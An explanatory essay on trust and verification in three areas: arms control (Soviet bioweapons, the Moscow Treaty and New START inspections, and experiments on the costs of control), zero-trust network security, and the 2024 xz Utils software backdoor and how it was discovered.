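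The first strong evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, which was plausible because livestock do get anthrax and people can catch it from their meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon to renounce biological weapons, was among the Western scientists who found the explanation credible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city to interview victims' families and plot where each victim had been in early April. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Farther out on the same line, animals had died in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April,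 which fit an airborne release but not infected meat.

The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the network. The British and American governments confronted Gorbachev privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied everything, but the experts left convinced that the programme was offensive. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and ordered it to stop. Russia then agreed with Britain and the United States on further visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and foreigners never got into the main military laboratories.

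The largest known violation of the treaty went on for about 16 years before any outsider had a reliable account of it. Satellites were little help, because a weapons plant looks much like a drug factory from above. Inspections might not have stopped it either. Soviet staff misled the 1991 visitors, who knew where to go only because Pasechnik had told them. But regular visits would have forced staff to hide the programme from people walking through its buildings, and given officials with doubts someone to tell.

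Without inspections, the Soviet side could not confirm American compliance either. Many of the programme's scientists believed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick and that the Americans were still making germ weapons. Alibek says he believed it until December 1991, when he toured American sites on a return visit and found derelict buildings and civilian research. If this belief was as sincere as he says, inspections in the United States might have weakened one of the programme's justifications years earlier.

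Member states tried to repair the convention in the 1990s by negotiating an inspection agreement. In 2001 the new George W. Bush administration rejected the draft because it had found 37 serious problems in it. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, American officials concluded that visits would expose legitimate defence research and companies' trade secrets without stopping a determined cheat. Other governments thought the draft was flawed but a reasonable compromise. No agreement has replaced it. UN secretary-general António Guterres told the members in December 2026 that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

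### The Moscow Treaty and cuts that both sides wanted

George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002. In the treaty, which is less than 500 words long, each side promised to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 long-range nuclear warheads in service by the end of 2012. It provided for no inspections of its own and did not define how to count warheads.

Supporters of the 2002 Moscow Treaty had serious reasons for leaving out inspection rules. The United States had already announced that it would make the cuts for its own reasons, and Russia could not afford to replace its ageing missiles. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, told senators that his country would have made the cuts whatever Russia did. He thought long treaties full of inspection rules were for enemies, and that insisting on them would treat Russia as one. A government that wants to cut its arsenal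 can also do so much faster if it doesn't first have to agree on how to prove it. The detailed START treaty of 1991 had taken about nine years to negotiate. The Senate approved the Moscow Treaty with no votes against.

The argument is that a party with nothing to gain from cheating will not cheat, so it does not depend on faith in Russian promises. Evidence such as budgets and the age of missiles can support this claim, but it bears on Russia's motives and not directly on its warheads.

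The supporters were right that the cuts would happen, and the United States reached its target more than three years early. But nobody could show this from agreed figures. START, which was still in force, counted each missile as carrying the standard number of warheads for its type, even if it carried fewer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* reports that in July 2009 the START count for the United States was more than 5,900 deployed warheads, while the Pentagon put the number below 2,200. Russia had to take the American government's word for the difference of about 3,700.

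The outcome is also a weaker test of good faith than it looks. START inspectors kept visiting both countries' bases until December 2009, so each side could see much of what the other was doing. The Moscow Treaty's limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire, so neither side could break it earlier. New START replaced the treaty in February 2011, so the limit never took effect. The Moscow Treaty also let both countries keep the warheads they took off their missiles, so either could have reversed much of the reduction.

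### New START, with inspectors and then without

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also capped launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, at 800. Its verification rules covered the actual number of warheads on each missile, which satellite images cannot show.

Under New START, each country could make 18 inspections a year. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) reports that both sides used all 18 in 2011. Each side made ten *Type One* inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight *Type Two* inspections, at sites with only non-deployed ones.

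1. The hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile at the base was carrying.
2. The inspectors chose one missile.
3. The hosts opened it. They could put covers over the warheads to protect their design, but the inspectors had to be able to count them, as Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains.
4. The inspectors compared the count with the declaration.

Every six months the two sides also exchanged a full database of their weapons and their locations. Between exchanges they notified each other of changes, such as a bomber leaving its home country for more than 24 hours. They had sent each other more than 2,300 such notices by May 2012. The negotiators had even specified the torches and "two rolls of adhesive tape" that inspectors could bring, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?*.

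Suppose Russia was at the warhead limit, with 500 deployed missiles, and secretly put one extra warhead on 50 of them. That would take it about 3 per cent over the limit. Ten random missile counts a year would have about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of those 50 missiles. If Russia had cheated on only five missiles, the chance would be about 10 per cent, but five extra warheads would make no military difference.

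The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic, intending to restart them. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors back. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States withheld its own data in response. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin would resume participation only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and France and Britain joined arms control talks. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but the two sides had lost most of their means of checking compliance.

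The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) shows fairly clearly what the Americans lost without inspections. Officials had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but they thought it was probably close to 1,550 warheads for much of the year and may have exceeded that by a small number at times. They could not certify that Russia was complying, and they acknowledged that inspections would have reduced their uncertainty without removing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that this assessment rested on national technical means. Such outside monitoring could apparently rule out a large violation, but it could not determine whether there had been a small one.

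On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's "central quantitative restrictions" for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did likewise. He did not mention inspections or data exchange in the speech, but he asked Russian agencies to keep a close watch on American weapons and missile defences (Kremlin, *Meeting with permanent members of the Security Council*, 2025). He was asking each side to rely on the other's restraint and on its own intelligence services.

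President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally replied, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Axios had reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi discussed a six-month informal understanding, but Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said on 17 February that he knew of "no such agreement" (Arms Control Association, 2026, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*).

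Informal limits have a precedent. In 1981 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abide by SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the Senate had never approved. *End of New START*, from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, argues that this helped keep things stable while the two countries negotiated START. In 2026, by contrast, there have been no talks. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in September that they should have begun "yesterday". China, which the Trump administration wants to include in talks, says that the United States and Russia must first cut their much larger arsenals.

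On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration promising "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". They set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to the Reuters report in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, as quoted in Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). At the start of December there were still no negotiations of any kind, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

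### Whether checking damages trust

Rumsfeld's claim that inspections are appropriate between enemies is a version of a more general objection, that people who feel distrusted behave worse. If that is true of states, a treaty with inspectors might produce less restraint than one without. The best-known evidence is a laboratory experiment that the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published in 2006 as *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

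Falk and Kosfeld put students in Zurich into anonymous pairs. One student, the *agent*, started with 120 points, and the other, the *principal*, with none. The agent could give up any number of points, and the principal received double that number. A selfish agent would give nothing. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. Agents stated what they would give in each case. On average, they gave less when the principal imposed a minimum.

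| Minimum available to the principal | Average given when left free | Average given under the minimum | Principals who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 26% |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 29% |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 48% |

With a minimum of 10, a principal who imposed it could expect 35 points, compared with 46 for one who left the agent free. The minimum made agents who would have given nothing give something, but a larger number gave less than they otherwise would have, and many of them explained that they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. They were apparently reacting to the principal's decision, because agents did not hold back when the experimenters built a similar minimum into the rules.

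Later experiments suggest that the effect is real but smaller and less dependable than it appears from these numbers. In a study published in 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 subjects. They again found hidden costs, but these were usually too small to outweigh what the principal gained from the minimum.

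Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic (2011) found that control did less harm when it seemed legitimate, either because it was not aimed at one particular agent or because it protected something the principal already owned. Gerhard Riener and Simon Wiederhold (2016) found that agents who had first played a cooperative game with their principal gave more overall than strangers did, but control reduced their giving by more. This fits the common intuition that checking up on a friend is more hurtful than checking up on a stranger.

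None of these experiments involved verification in the sense used here, which is inspecting what somebody has done. A minimum limits what the agent can do. The principal in Zurich learned exactly what the agent gave, so the agent had no chance to lie. An experiment by David Dickinson and Marie Claire Villeval (2008) is closer, because the principal chose how often to check an agent's work. Most agents worked harder when the principal checked more. Some worked less hard once the checking passed a certain level, mainly when they had some personal connection with the principal.

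There are several reasons to discount these results for states. The experiments measure generosity, and an agent who felt slighted could be less generous. A state in an arms treaty normally keeps to a limit because it expects the other side to do the same, not out of generosity, so evidence that the other side is complying gives it a reason to continue. Treaty inspections are also usually mutual, and Schnedler and Vadovic's results suggest that people mind a control less when it does not single them out. Finally, a state's goodwill depends on who governs it, and New START lasted 15 years, under four American presidencies, while an agent in Zurich made one decision in one afternoon.

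The history of these treaties gives little sign that inspections harmed relations. In 2012 American officials called New START's first year of inspections "positive and pragmatic". Michael Elliott, who represented the American military chiefs in the negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that "relationships really matter a lot", and described experienced staff teaching the next generation. The inspections ended because of a pandemic and a war. This evidence is weak, because states that get on well are also more likely to agree to inspections.

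The experiments are probably more relevant to two narrower situations. If one state imposes inspections that it would not accept itself, the officials who host them may well do only the minimum. And if a state is willing to go further than any treaty requires, insisting on proof can delay or discourage it. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service, and Gorbachev answered with similar steps eight days later. Neither asked for inspections. The Soviet Union broke up that December, so waiting for an agreed way to count the weapons might have lost the chance. But American officials later doubted whether Russia had done everything it promised, and they had no agreed way to find out.

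States may also object to inspections because they could expose secrets. This worried the Americans who rejected the biological inspection agreement in 2001, as it had worried the Soviet officials at Votkinsk when the X-ray machine arrived. Better methods can reduce this risk, as the covers on New START's warheads did, but no method will help if the other side objects to being doubted at all.

### When good faith is enough

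Going without checks is reasonable if the other side has little to gain by cheating, would find it hard to hide, or could not do much damage before somebody noticed. One of these conditions can be enough if it holds strongly. In 2002 neither the United States nor Russia had much reason to exceed the Moscow Treaty's limits, so the lack of verification did little harm. Germ weapons met none of the three conditions. The Soviet military valued them and believed the Americans had them, an ordinary-looking factory could hide them, and the Soviet programme could have armed missiles with smallpox before outsiders knew it existed.

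New START's limits without its inspectors fall somewhere in between. Both countries have an incentive to add warheads, or at least fear that the other has. An extra warhead under a missile's nose cone is easy to hide, unlike a launcher or a submarine. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The harm would build up gradually, since loading American submarines, for example, would take many months because each has to return to port. Bombers are the exception. Either country could load hundreds of weapons onto them fairly quickly, and the United States could do it in days or weeks.

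A few dozen hidden warheads would hardly change what either side could do in a war, since each already has well over a thousand. On this reasoning, accepting Putin's offer for a year would have been a modest risk for the United States. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, argued for accepting it and warned the Senate that Russia might otherwise add warheads quickly while the United States was also dealing with China's build-up. The case weakens the longer such an arrangement lasts. Elliott expects that without inspections, intelligence agencies will give wider ranges for the size of Russia's forces, and commanders will "ask for more stuff" to cover the top of the range. Both sides could then end up with more weapons even if neither had cheated.

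Inspections can make cheating harder to hide and shorten the time before it is discovered. They do less to reduce the incentive to cheat, which can change faster than a treaty can. Russia's government had little reason to exceed its limits in 2002, but twenty years later it was fighting a war against an American-armed neighbour. Governments agree to inspections most easily when relations are good, which is also when inspections seem least necessary. Once relations have soured, it may be too late to agree on them, and few people may still know how to run them. Elliott said that experienced inspectors used to train their successors, but that this "train has been broken now."

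## Zero trust in company networks

Security engineers borrowed the phrase "trust but verify" from arms control, but many companies verified little. For decades they guarded the boundary between their networks and the internet and trusted almost everything inside. Under the main alternative, *zero trust*, a company checks each request and does not trust any user, device or traffic on the basis of its location.

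### The guarded wall

*Never Trust, Always Verify*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares the older design to a castle. Guards at a single gate examine each visitor, who can then wander almost anywhere. In a network, the gate is a firewall. An employee at home gets through it with a *virtual private network* (VPN), an encrypted link that makes a distant laptop part of the internal network. Many of the company's servers will then accept requests from the laptop simply because it is inside.

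Perimeter security worked reasonably well when employees used office computers and companies kept their data in the same building. It works less well when staff work from home and the data sits on another company's servers. It also does little to stop an intruder who is already inside the network. In the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management that came to light in 2015, hackers entered with stolen credentials, installed a back door and moved from system to system. According to *Zero Trust Cybersecurity*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, the breach exposed an estimated 22.1 million records.

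Engineers had been criticizing reliance on a single outer wall since at least 2004, when a group called the Jericho Forum began arguing against it. The name "zero trust" came from John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) compared the usual network to an M&M, which has a hard shell and a soft middle. Its main example of what could go wrong was a thief called Philip Cummings.

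Cummings worked in 1999 and 2000 on the help desk of TeleData Communications, which supplied software to the three big American credit bureaus. The job gave him the passwords and subscription codes of the bureaus' clients. A criminal group offered him $60 for each credit report he could supply, and he set up a laptop that let his partners download the reports themselves. The downloads went on until 2002, after he had left the job. The credit bureaus never noticed them, and it was Ford Motor Credit, one of their customers, that found the scheme after looking into its bills and hearing complaints from victims. By then the thieves had taken about 30,000 identities and at least $2.7 million. A court sentenced Cummings to 14 years in prison.

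The case is only partly about perimeter security, because the thieves had working client codes and the credit bureaus' systems treated them as paying customers. A stronger perimeter would not have helped, but cancelling the codes when Cummings left would have, and so would noticing that one customer was suddenly requesting thousands of extra reports. The bureaus checked once, when they issued the codes, and relied on that check for years.

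### Kindervag's reading of Reagan

Kindervag blamed this kind of failure partly on Reagan's proverb. Security staff had made "trust but verify" their motto, he wrote, but they "trust a lot but verify very little", because trusting people is the default and checking on them is hard work. He also thought they had misunderstood the original. In his account, "there was no trust" between the two countries that signed the 1987 missile treaty, and it succeeded entirely through verification, because each country knew that the other would be watching closely.

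Kindervag is about half right. American inspectors at the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory did put the burden of proof on the Soviets, but each government also had to place some trust in the other about the places its inspectors could not visit. Kindervag also reads too much into the laughter at the signing ceremony, which he takes as a sign that both leaders were in on the joke. In the transcript he quotes, the laughter follows Gorbachev's complaint about the repetition, not the proverb itself.

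His complaint about his own profession does not depend on the history. American and Soviet negotiators argued for years about what to inspect and knew roughly what they were leaving unchecked, while a company that never reads its logs has usually not decided what to check.

Kindervag's second argument was that trust does not apply to packets, the small blocks of data in which networks carry every message. Unlike people, packets have no intentions, good or bad. Each packet is labelled with the addresses of its sender and receiver, but the sender's address may be false. Kindervag concluded that engineers should stop trusting packets as if they were people.

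This is persuasive if trust means confidence in somebody's goodwill, but a company can also trust a packet in the sense of relying on it, and be harmed as a result. *Trust-Based Security; Or, Trust Considered Harmful* (Singer and Bishop, 2020) gives the example of servers that accept a connection because of the address it seems to come from, even though attackers can forge addresses. Singer and Bishop count this reliance as trust and see it as the problem. So the better reason for Kindervag's advice is that an address is poor evidence of where a packet came from.

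### What "verify and never trust" means in practice

Kindervag proposed to turn the motto round into "verify and never trust". He gave three rules to go with it.

- Protect every connection to a company's systems in the same way, whether it starts inside the building or outside.
- Give people access only to what their jobs require. He cites State Department employees who looked up presidential candidates' passport files in 2008, one of them out of "idle curiosity". They could do it because the system let them.
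- Inspect and record all traffic, including internal traffic, and tell employees that you are doing so.

No company can follow the slogan literally, because a company that relied on no one could not let anyone open a file. As Kindervag describes zero trust, users state who they are, the company gives them access to a particular resource on that basis, and it then watches what they do. This is "trust but verify" with the verifying actually done. Forrester's sales pitch to the US government three years later, *Developing a Framework to Improve Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), has the same tension. It calls "trust, but verify" obsolete, then promises that zero trust will not delay data "so that it can be 'verified'".

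The order shifted firmly to "verify then trust" in 2020, when NIST published SP 800-207, its standard description of zero trust. Under this standard, a company checks both the person and the device before opening a connection, and keeps checking afterwards.

### One request, step by step

The standard, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), describes several ways to build such a network. In a common one, a human resources employee working from home would go through roughly these steps to open the staff database.

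1. **Request.** Software on her laptop asks for the database. The database accepts connections only through a gateway in front of it, the *policy enforcement point*.
2. **Identity.** She proves who she is, typically with a password and a second factor such as a code from her phone.
3. **Device state.** The laptop presents a credential that the company issued to it. A monitoring system reports whether its software is up to date and whether it has any known flaws or unapproved programs.
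4. **Decision.** A program called the *policy engine* compares all this with the company's rules for the database. It can also take account of the time, her location, her recent behaviour and reports of current attacks. It grants or refuses the request and records the decision.
5. **Limited session.** If the answer is yes, a companion program, the *policy administrator*, tells the gateway to open an encrypted channel between her laptop and the database. The session may let her read records but not change them. It does not let her into the payroll system, which needs a request of its own.
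6. **Re-check.** The system keeps watching. It may ask her to prove her identity again after a set time, or when she does something unusual, and it can cut the connection at any point.

The policy engine can require a request to meet every condition on a list, or it can add up a score. Suppose a company gives 40 points for a password with a second factor, 30 for an up-to-date company laptop, 20 for normal working hours and 10 for being in the office. The staff database requires 80 points and the office calendar 50. The employee at home on a weekday afternoon scores 90 and gets both. A thief with her password and phone, using another laptop that same afternoon, scores 60 and gets only the calendar. Scores are flexible, but they let strength in one respect make up for weakness in another. If the company lowered the database's threshold to 60, perhaps because staff complained, the thief would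 get into it too.

Rose and colleagues allow some reliance on earlier checks, which may have happened "sometime recently" rather than at the moment of the request. Some area behind the gateway also always remains where the system checks nothing further. They compare it to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint mingles freely at the gates. They advise making that area as small as possible, ideally one database instead of a whole building's network.

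### What a stolen password gets

Suppose an attacker sends the same employee a fake login page and she types in her password. The table shows what happens next in a fairly typical version of each design.

| Stage | Guarded wall | Zero trust |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | The VPN accepts the password | The gateway also wants the second factor |
| The attacker's laptop | Nobody examines it | It has no company credential, so the policy engine refuses it or allows only low-risk systems |
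| Time and place | They make no difference | An odd hour or country leads to a demand for more proof, or a refusal |
| Other systems | The attacker can look for servers and try each one | The session reaches only the staff database |
| Copying records | It continues until somebody notices | An unusual volume sets off an alert and can end the session |

Part of the benefit in the table's first row comes from requiring a second factor, which many companies with a traditional network perimeter also do at the VPN. The benefits specific to zero trust are mostly in the lower rows, where it limits how far an intruder can get after passing the first check.

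Zero trust gives less protection against an attacker who controls an employee's laptop and can get past the second factor. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that this attacker may still be able to read whatever the employee can. In their example, an employee in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, and the system raises an alert if the number passes 100. An attacker who copied 25 records every working day would have more than 6,000 after a year. Added to the employee's own work, that would be at most 55 records on a normal day, well below the alert threshold.

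The same limit applies to dishonest employees. Cynthia Whitehead, another of Kindervag's examples, put more than a dozen former employees back on her company's payroll and collected their wages, taking about $300,000 over three years. Her job required access to those records, so a policy engine would probably have approved it. To catch the fraud, someone would have had to ask why people who had left were still being paid.

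### Google's network without an inside

Google is the best-known company to have made the change. After hackers broke into its systems in 2009, in an attack later known as Operation Aurora, it began a redesign that it called BeyondCorp. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) explains that anyone who breached the perimeter had fairly easy access to the company's privileged internal network. Google therefore set out to do without a privileged network and put its internal applications on the internet, behind checks on the user and the device. An engineer in a café would go through the same checks as one at headquarters.

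Google's *A new approach to enterprise security* says that most employees now use the system every day, without a traditional VPN. *Google BeyondCorp*, by Google's competitor Twingate, says that the effort began in 2011 and that the rollout took most of the decade. According to Google's *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN, improve security*, staff moved over in groups, engineers dealt with unusual cases one by one, and the help desk needed tools to work out why the system had refused someone access. Google also ran an internal publicity campaign.

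BeyondCorp shows that a very large company can operate this way, which was far from obvious in 2010. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary company can, because Google had thousands of engineers and built much of the system itself. Google also sells a product based on BeyondCorp, so its descriptions of the system are partly advertising.

### The American government's progress

Zero trust is harder to adopt in the US government, which has many old systems and no single owner. President Joe Biden ordered federal agencies to adopt it in May 2021, a few months after the discovery that hackers had got into several of them through updates to SolarWinds software. Agencies had until September 2024 to meet specific requirements. In March of that year, the research firm Gartner (2024) predicted that three quarters of them would fail to implement zero trust policies through 2026, citing broad requirements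 and late funding.

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, published *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust*, a review of 22 civilian agencies. Five had addressed all the guidance GAO looked at and 17 (77 per cent) had not. This result does not vindicate Gartner, because GAO and Gartner measured different things. GAO assessed the agencies' plans, not their networks, so an agency could do well with weak defences or badly with strong ones. The headline of Bracken (2026), *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, therefore overstates the audit's findings.

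GAO told the departments of Agriculture, Education and Energy, among others, to finish identifying the *actors* on their systems, meaning the people and programs that use them. A policy engine can hardly decide whether to admit an actor that the department has not identified. Agencies were also supposed to record how far they had implemented zero trust on each of their most important systems. Bracken reports that 13 had done so fully, six partly and three not at all. Officials blamed shortages of staff and money.

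The armed forces have a separate deadline in 2027. On 27 November 2026 Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, possibly exposing tactical, personnel and logistics data (Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*). Experts took this as a sign that zero trust is "a moving target" (Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*). They may be right, but we can learn little about zero trust from the breach until investigators establish how the hackers got in and which checks were running at the time.

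### Whether it reduces breaches

Surveys find that many organizations have begun to adopt zero trust, but few have applied it widely. In Gartner's *Top 3 Recommendations From the 2024 State of Zero-Trust Adoption Survey* (2024), 63 per cent of organizations had fully or partly implemented a zero trust strategy, but the typical strategy covered half or less of the organization's systems. Accenture, a consulting firm, found that 88 per cent had run into significant difficulties, as quoted in Network World's *Zero trust isn't broken, but most companies are doing it wrong* (2026).

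Two publications describe a Gartner figure on zero trust failures differently. Network World reports that 35 per cent of those who had tried zero trust suffered failures that harmed their organization. iTnews' *State of Security 2026* reports that the same 35 per cent had a failure that disrupted the zero trust project. The figure could therefore describe failures as minor as a delayed project or as serious as nurses being locked out of patient records.

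None of these surveys measures whether zero trust leads to fewer or smaller breaches. Ordr's *zero trust statistics*, a security vendor's page, gives the widely repeated figure that zero trust saves an average of $1.76 million per breach. This matches the difference found in IBM's 2021 survey of breached companies, where the average breach cost $5.04 million at companies without zero trust and $3.28 million at those with a mature programme. The survey is some evidence that breaches cost less under zero trust, but it cannot show that they become rarer, because every company in it had been breached. Companies that finish a zero trust programme also tend to have bigger security teams and newer equipment, which could explain much of the difference in cost.

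Good evidence that zero trust works better than older strategies would be hard to get. Rose and colleagues wrote in 2020 that measures for comparing them still had to be developed. Counting breaches could mislead, because a company that starts recording all its traffic will discover intrusions it would previously have missed, and may look less secure as a result. A fairer measure might be how many systems an intruder reaches before being caught. Companies could measure this by hiring testers to attack two similar departments, one before it adopts zero trust and one after.

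For now, the case for zero trust rests mainly on reasoning about how attacks work. That reasoning is fairly strong, because intruders do spread through networks that don't check them, and blocking their routes should make spreading harder. It is much less clear how much harder, and at what cost.

### What a zero trust network still trusts

Critics point out that these checks, like any others, move trust without removing it. Whoever controls the policy engine or the *identity provider*, the service that confirms who users are, controls everything behind the gateway. Singer and Bishop write that when networks replaced easily forged addresses with cryptographic keys, trust was "merely shifted" to the keys and the people who manage them.

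At the DefCon hacking conference in 2025, researchers from the British firm AmberWolf presented flaws in zero trust products from three vendors. One of them, Richard Warren, said customers were "actually putting a lot of trust into these vendors", according to Network World. Rose and colleagues also warn that an administrator's mistake, or an outage at the cloud company that hosts the policy engine, could stop an organization from working.

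Defenders of zero trust reply that a flaw in one product should not expose the whole network, because other controls remain. Rose and colleagues recommend recording and auditing every change to the policy engine's settings. Relying on the engine can also be much safer than relying on every laptop. Suppose a company has 2,000 laptops, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being taken over in a year. The chance that an attacker takes over at least one is about 86 per cent, and under the old design one may be enough to reach everything. A policy engine ten times as likely to be taken over as any single laptop would still have only a 1 in 100 chance.

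The weakness in this argument is that attackers choose their targets, and they will put far more effort into the policy engine than into a random laptop. A successful attack on the engine also does more damage. The trade is still usually good because a security team can examine one program much more closely than 2,000 laptops. But the company has to actually examine it, and a buyer who has heard that the product requires no trust may not bother.

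### Whether the name misleads

The main trouble with the name "zero trust" is that nobody has built a network without any trust in it. Rose and colleagues do not claim otherwise in the NIST standard. They say that uncertainty can be reduced but not eliminated, and they call the policy engine's decision procedure a "trust algorithm". Singer and Bishop complain that neither the standard nor its predecessor defines trust.

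The name is also useful for marketing. Experts told CSIS that some people in government still saw zero trust as a marketing gimmick. According to Network World, Morey Haber, an adviser at the security company BeyondTrust, said on a podcast that he had yet to see a remote access product that delivered more than 10 to 15 per cent of the required controls.

The name "zero trust" has helped to change habits. Kindervag wanted engineers to notice how often they used the word "trust" to avoid a question, and a blunt slogan probably helped more than a careful one would have. The "zero" makes most sense as a claim about location, since being inside the building should not by itself be a reason for trust. "Verify then trust" describes the rest of the approach more accurately.

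### The burden on staff

Constant checks can wear people out. Rose and colleagues cite research on *security fatigue*, in which users face so many rules and prompts that their work suffers. In studies of two-factor authentication, some employees readily accepted the extra step if it was quick, while others resented using their own phones or felt watched. A new system will also refuse some legitimate requests until engineers have adjusted its rules.

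Google's experience was better. Saltonstall (2017), in *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive*, reports that new employees got started more easily without a VPN and that staff could fix many access problems themselves. ISC2, an association of security professionals, suggests in *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025) that people have grown used to a few prompts a day because they read so much about cyberattacks. This impression is plausible, but it is not based on measurement.

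Too many login prompts can make a network less secure, because people who approve many requests a day tend not to look closely at each one. In 2022 an attacker who had the password for an Uber contractor's account sent the contractor repeated login requests until the contractor approved one. Companies can avoid much of this risk by relying mostly on automatic checks, such as checks of the laptop's software, and asking people for proof only when something looks unusual.

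## The xz backdoor and software accepted on reputation

A company that checks every request on its network still accepts most outside software because of who wrote it. In March 2024 an engineer discovered a *backdoor* (a hidden way in) in xz Utils, a set of compression tools that much of Linux depends on. A volunteer had planted it after spending more than two years building an excellent record.

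### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained xz since the 2000s, unpaid and largely alone. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first, small patch (Cox, 2024, *Timeline of the xz open source attack*). More patches followed, and the early ones still look harmless.

In April 2022 someone using the name "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's patches. In early June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until xz had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". About two weeks later someone using the name "Dennis Ens" expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. Many of the email addresses behind this pressure appear nowhere else on the internet,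 even in leaked databases, so Tan or an accomplice probably invented these people. By the end of June Collin was describing Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". The Intercept (2024) reports that by December 2022 Tan was adding code directly, without needing anyone's approval. Tan published a first release the following March.

Tan's standing in the project also helped Tan outside it. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source programs by *fuzzing* them, or feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. In July 2023 Tan submitted a request to stop it testing a feature of xz that the backdoor would later use. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024), a bot labelled the request "ready to merge" because Tan had a history of contributions and was a listed contact for xz. The change was soon merged.

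### Why the source and the package differed

Anyone can read xz's source code in its public *repository*, which records every change. But Linux distributions, such as Debian and Fedora, often build their packages from a *release tarball*, an archive that a maintainer prepares and uploads. Even an honest tarball usually differs from the repository, because maintainers add setup scripts and manuals that other people would otherwise have to generate. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on and found that only 10 used an archive generated automatically from the project's repository.

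Tan split the backdoor between the two places.

1. On 23 February 2024 Tan added some test files to the repository, two of which contained the backdoor in scrambled form. A compression program needs odd and damaged files to test itself on, so nobody expected these to be readable.
2. The next day Tan released version 5.6.0. Its tarball included an altered build script that was not in the repository.
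3. When a distribution built xz from the tarball, the script checked whether it was making a Debian or Fedora type of package for 64-bit PCs. If so, it unpacked the backdoor and put it into xz's library, liblzma.
4. On the finished system, the backdoor got into OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use xz, but some distributions had modified it to work with another component that does. The backdoor replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to check login keys, so that whoever held the attacker's private key could run commands on the server without logging in.

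### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logins on his Debian test machines were using too much processor time. Attempting to log in under a nonexistent name took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay came from the backdoor searching the computer's memory for the functions it was designed to replace. Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, traced the delay to liblzma and told Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March. He published his findings the next day in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024).

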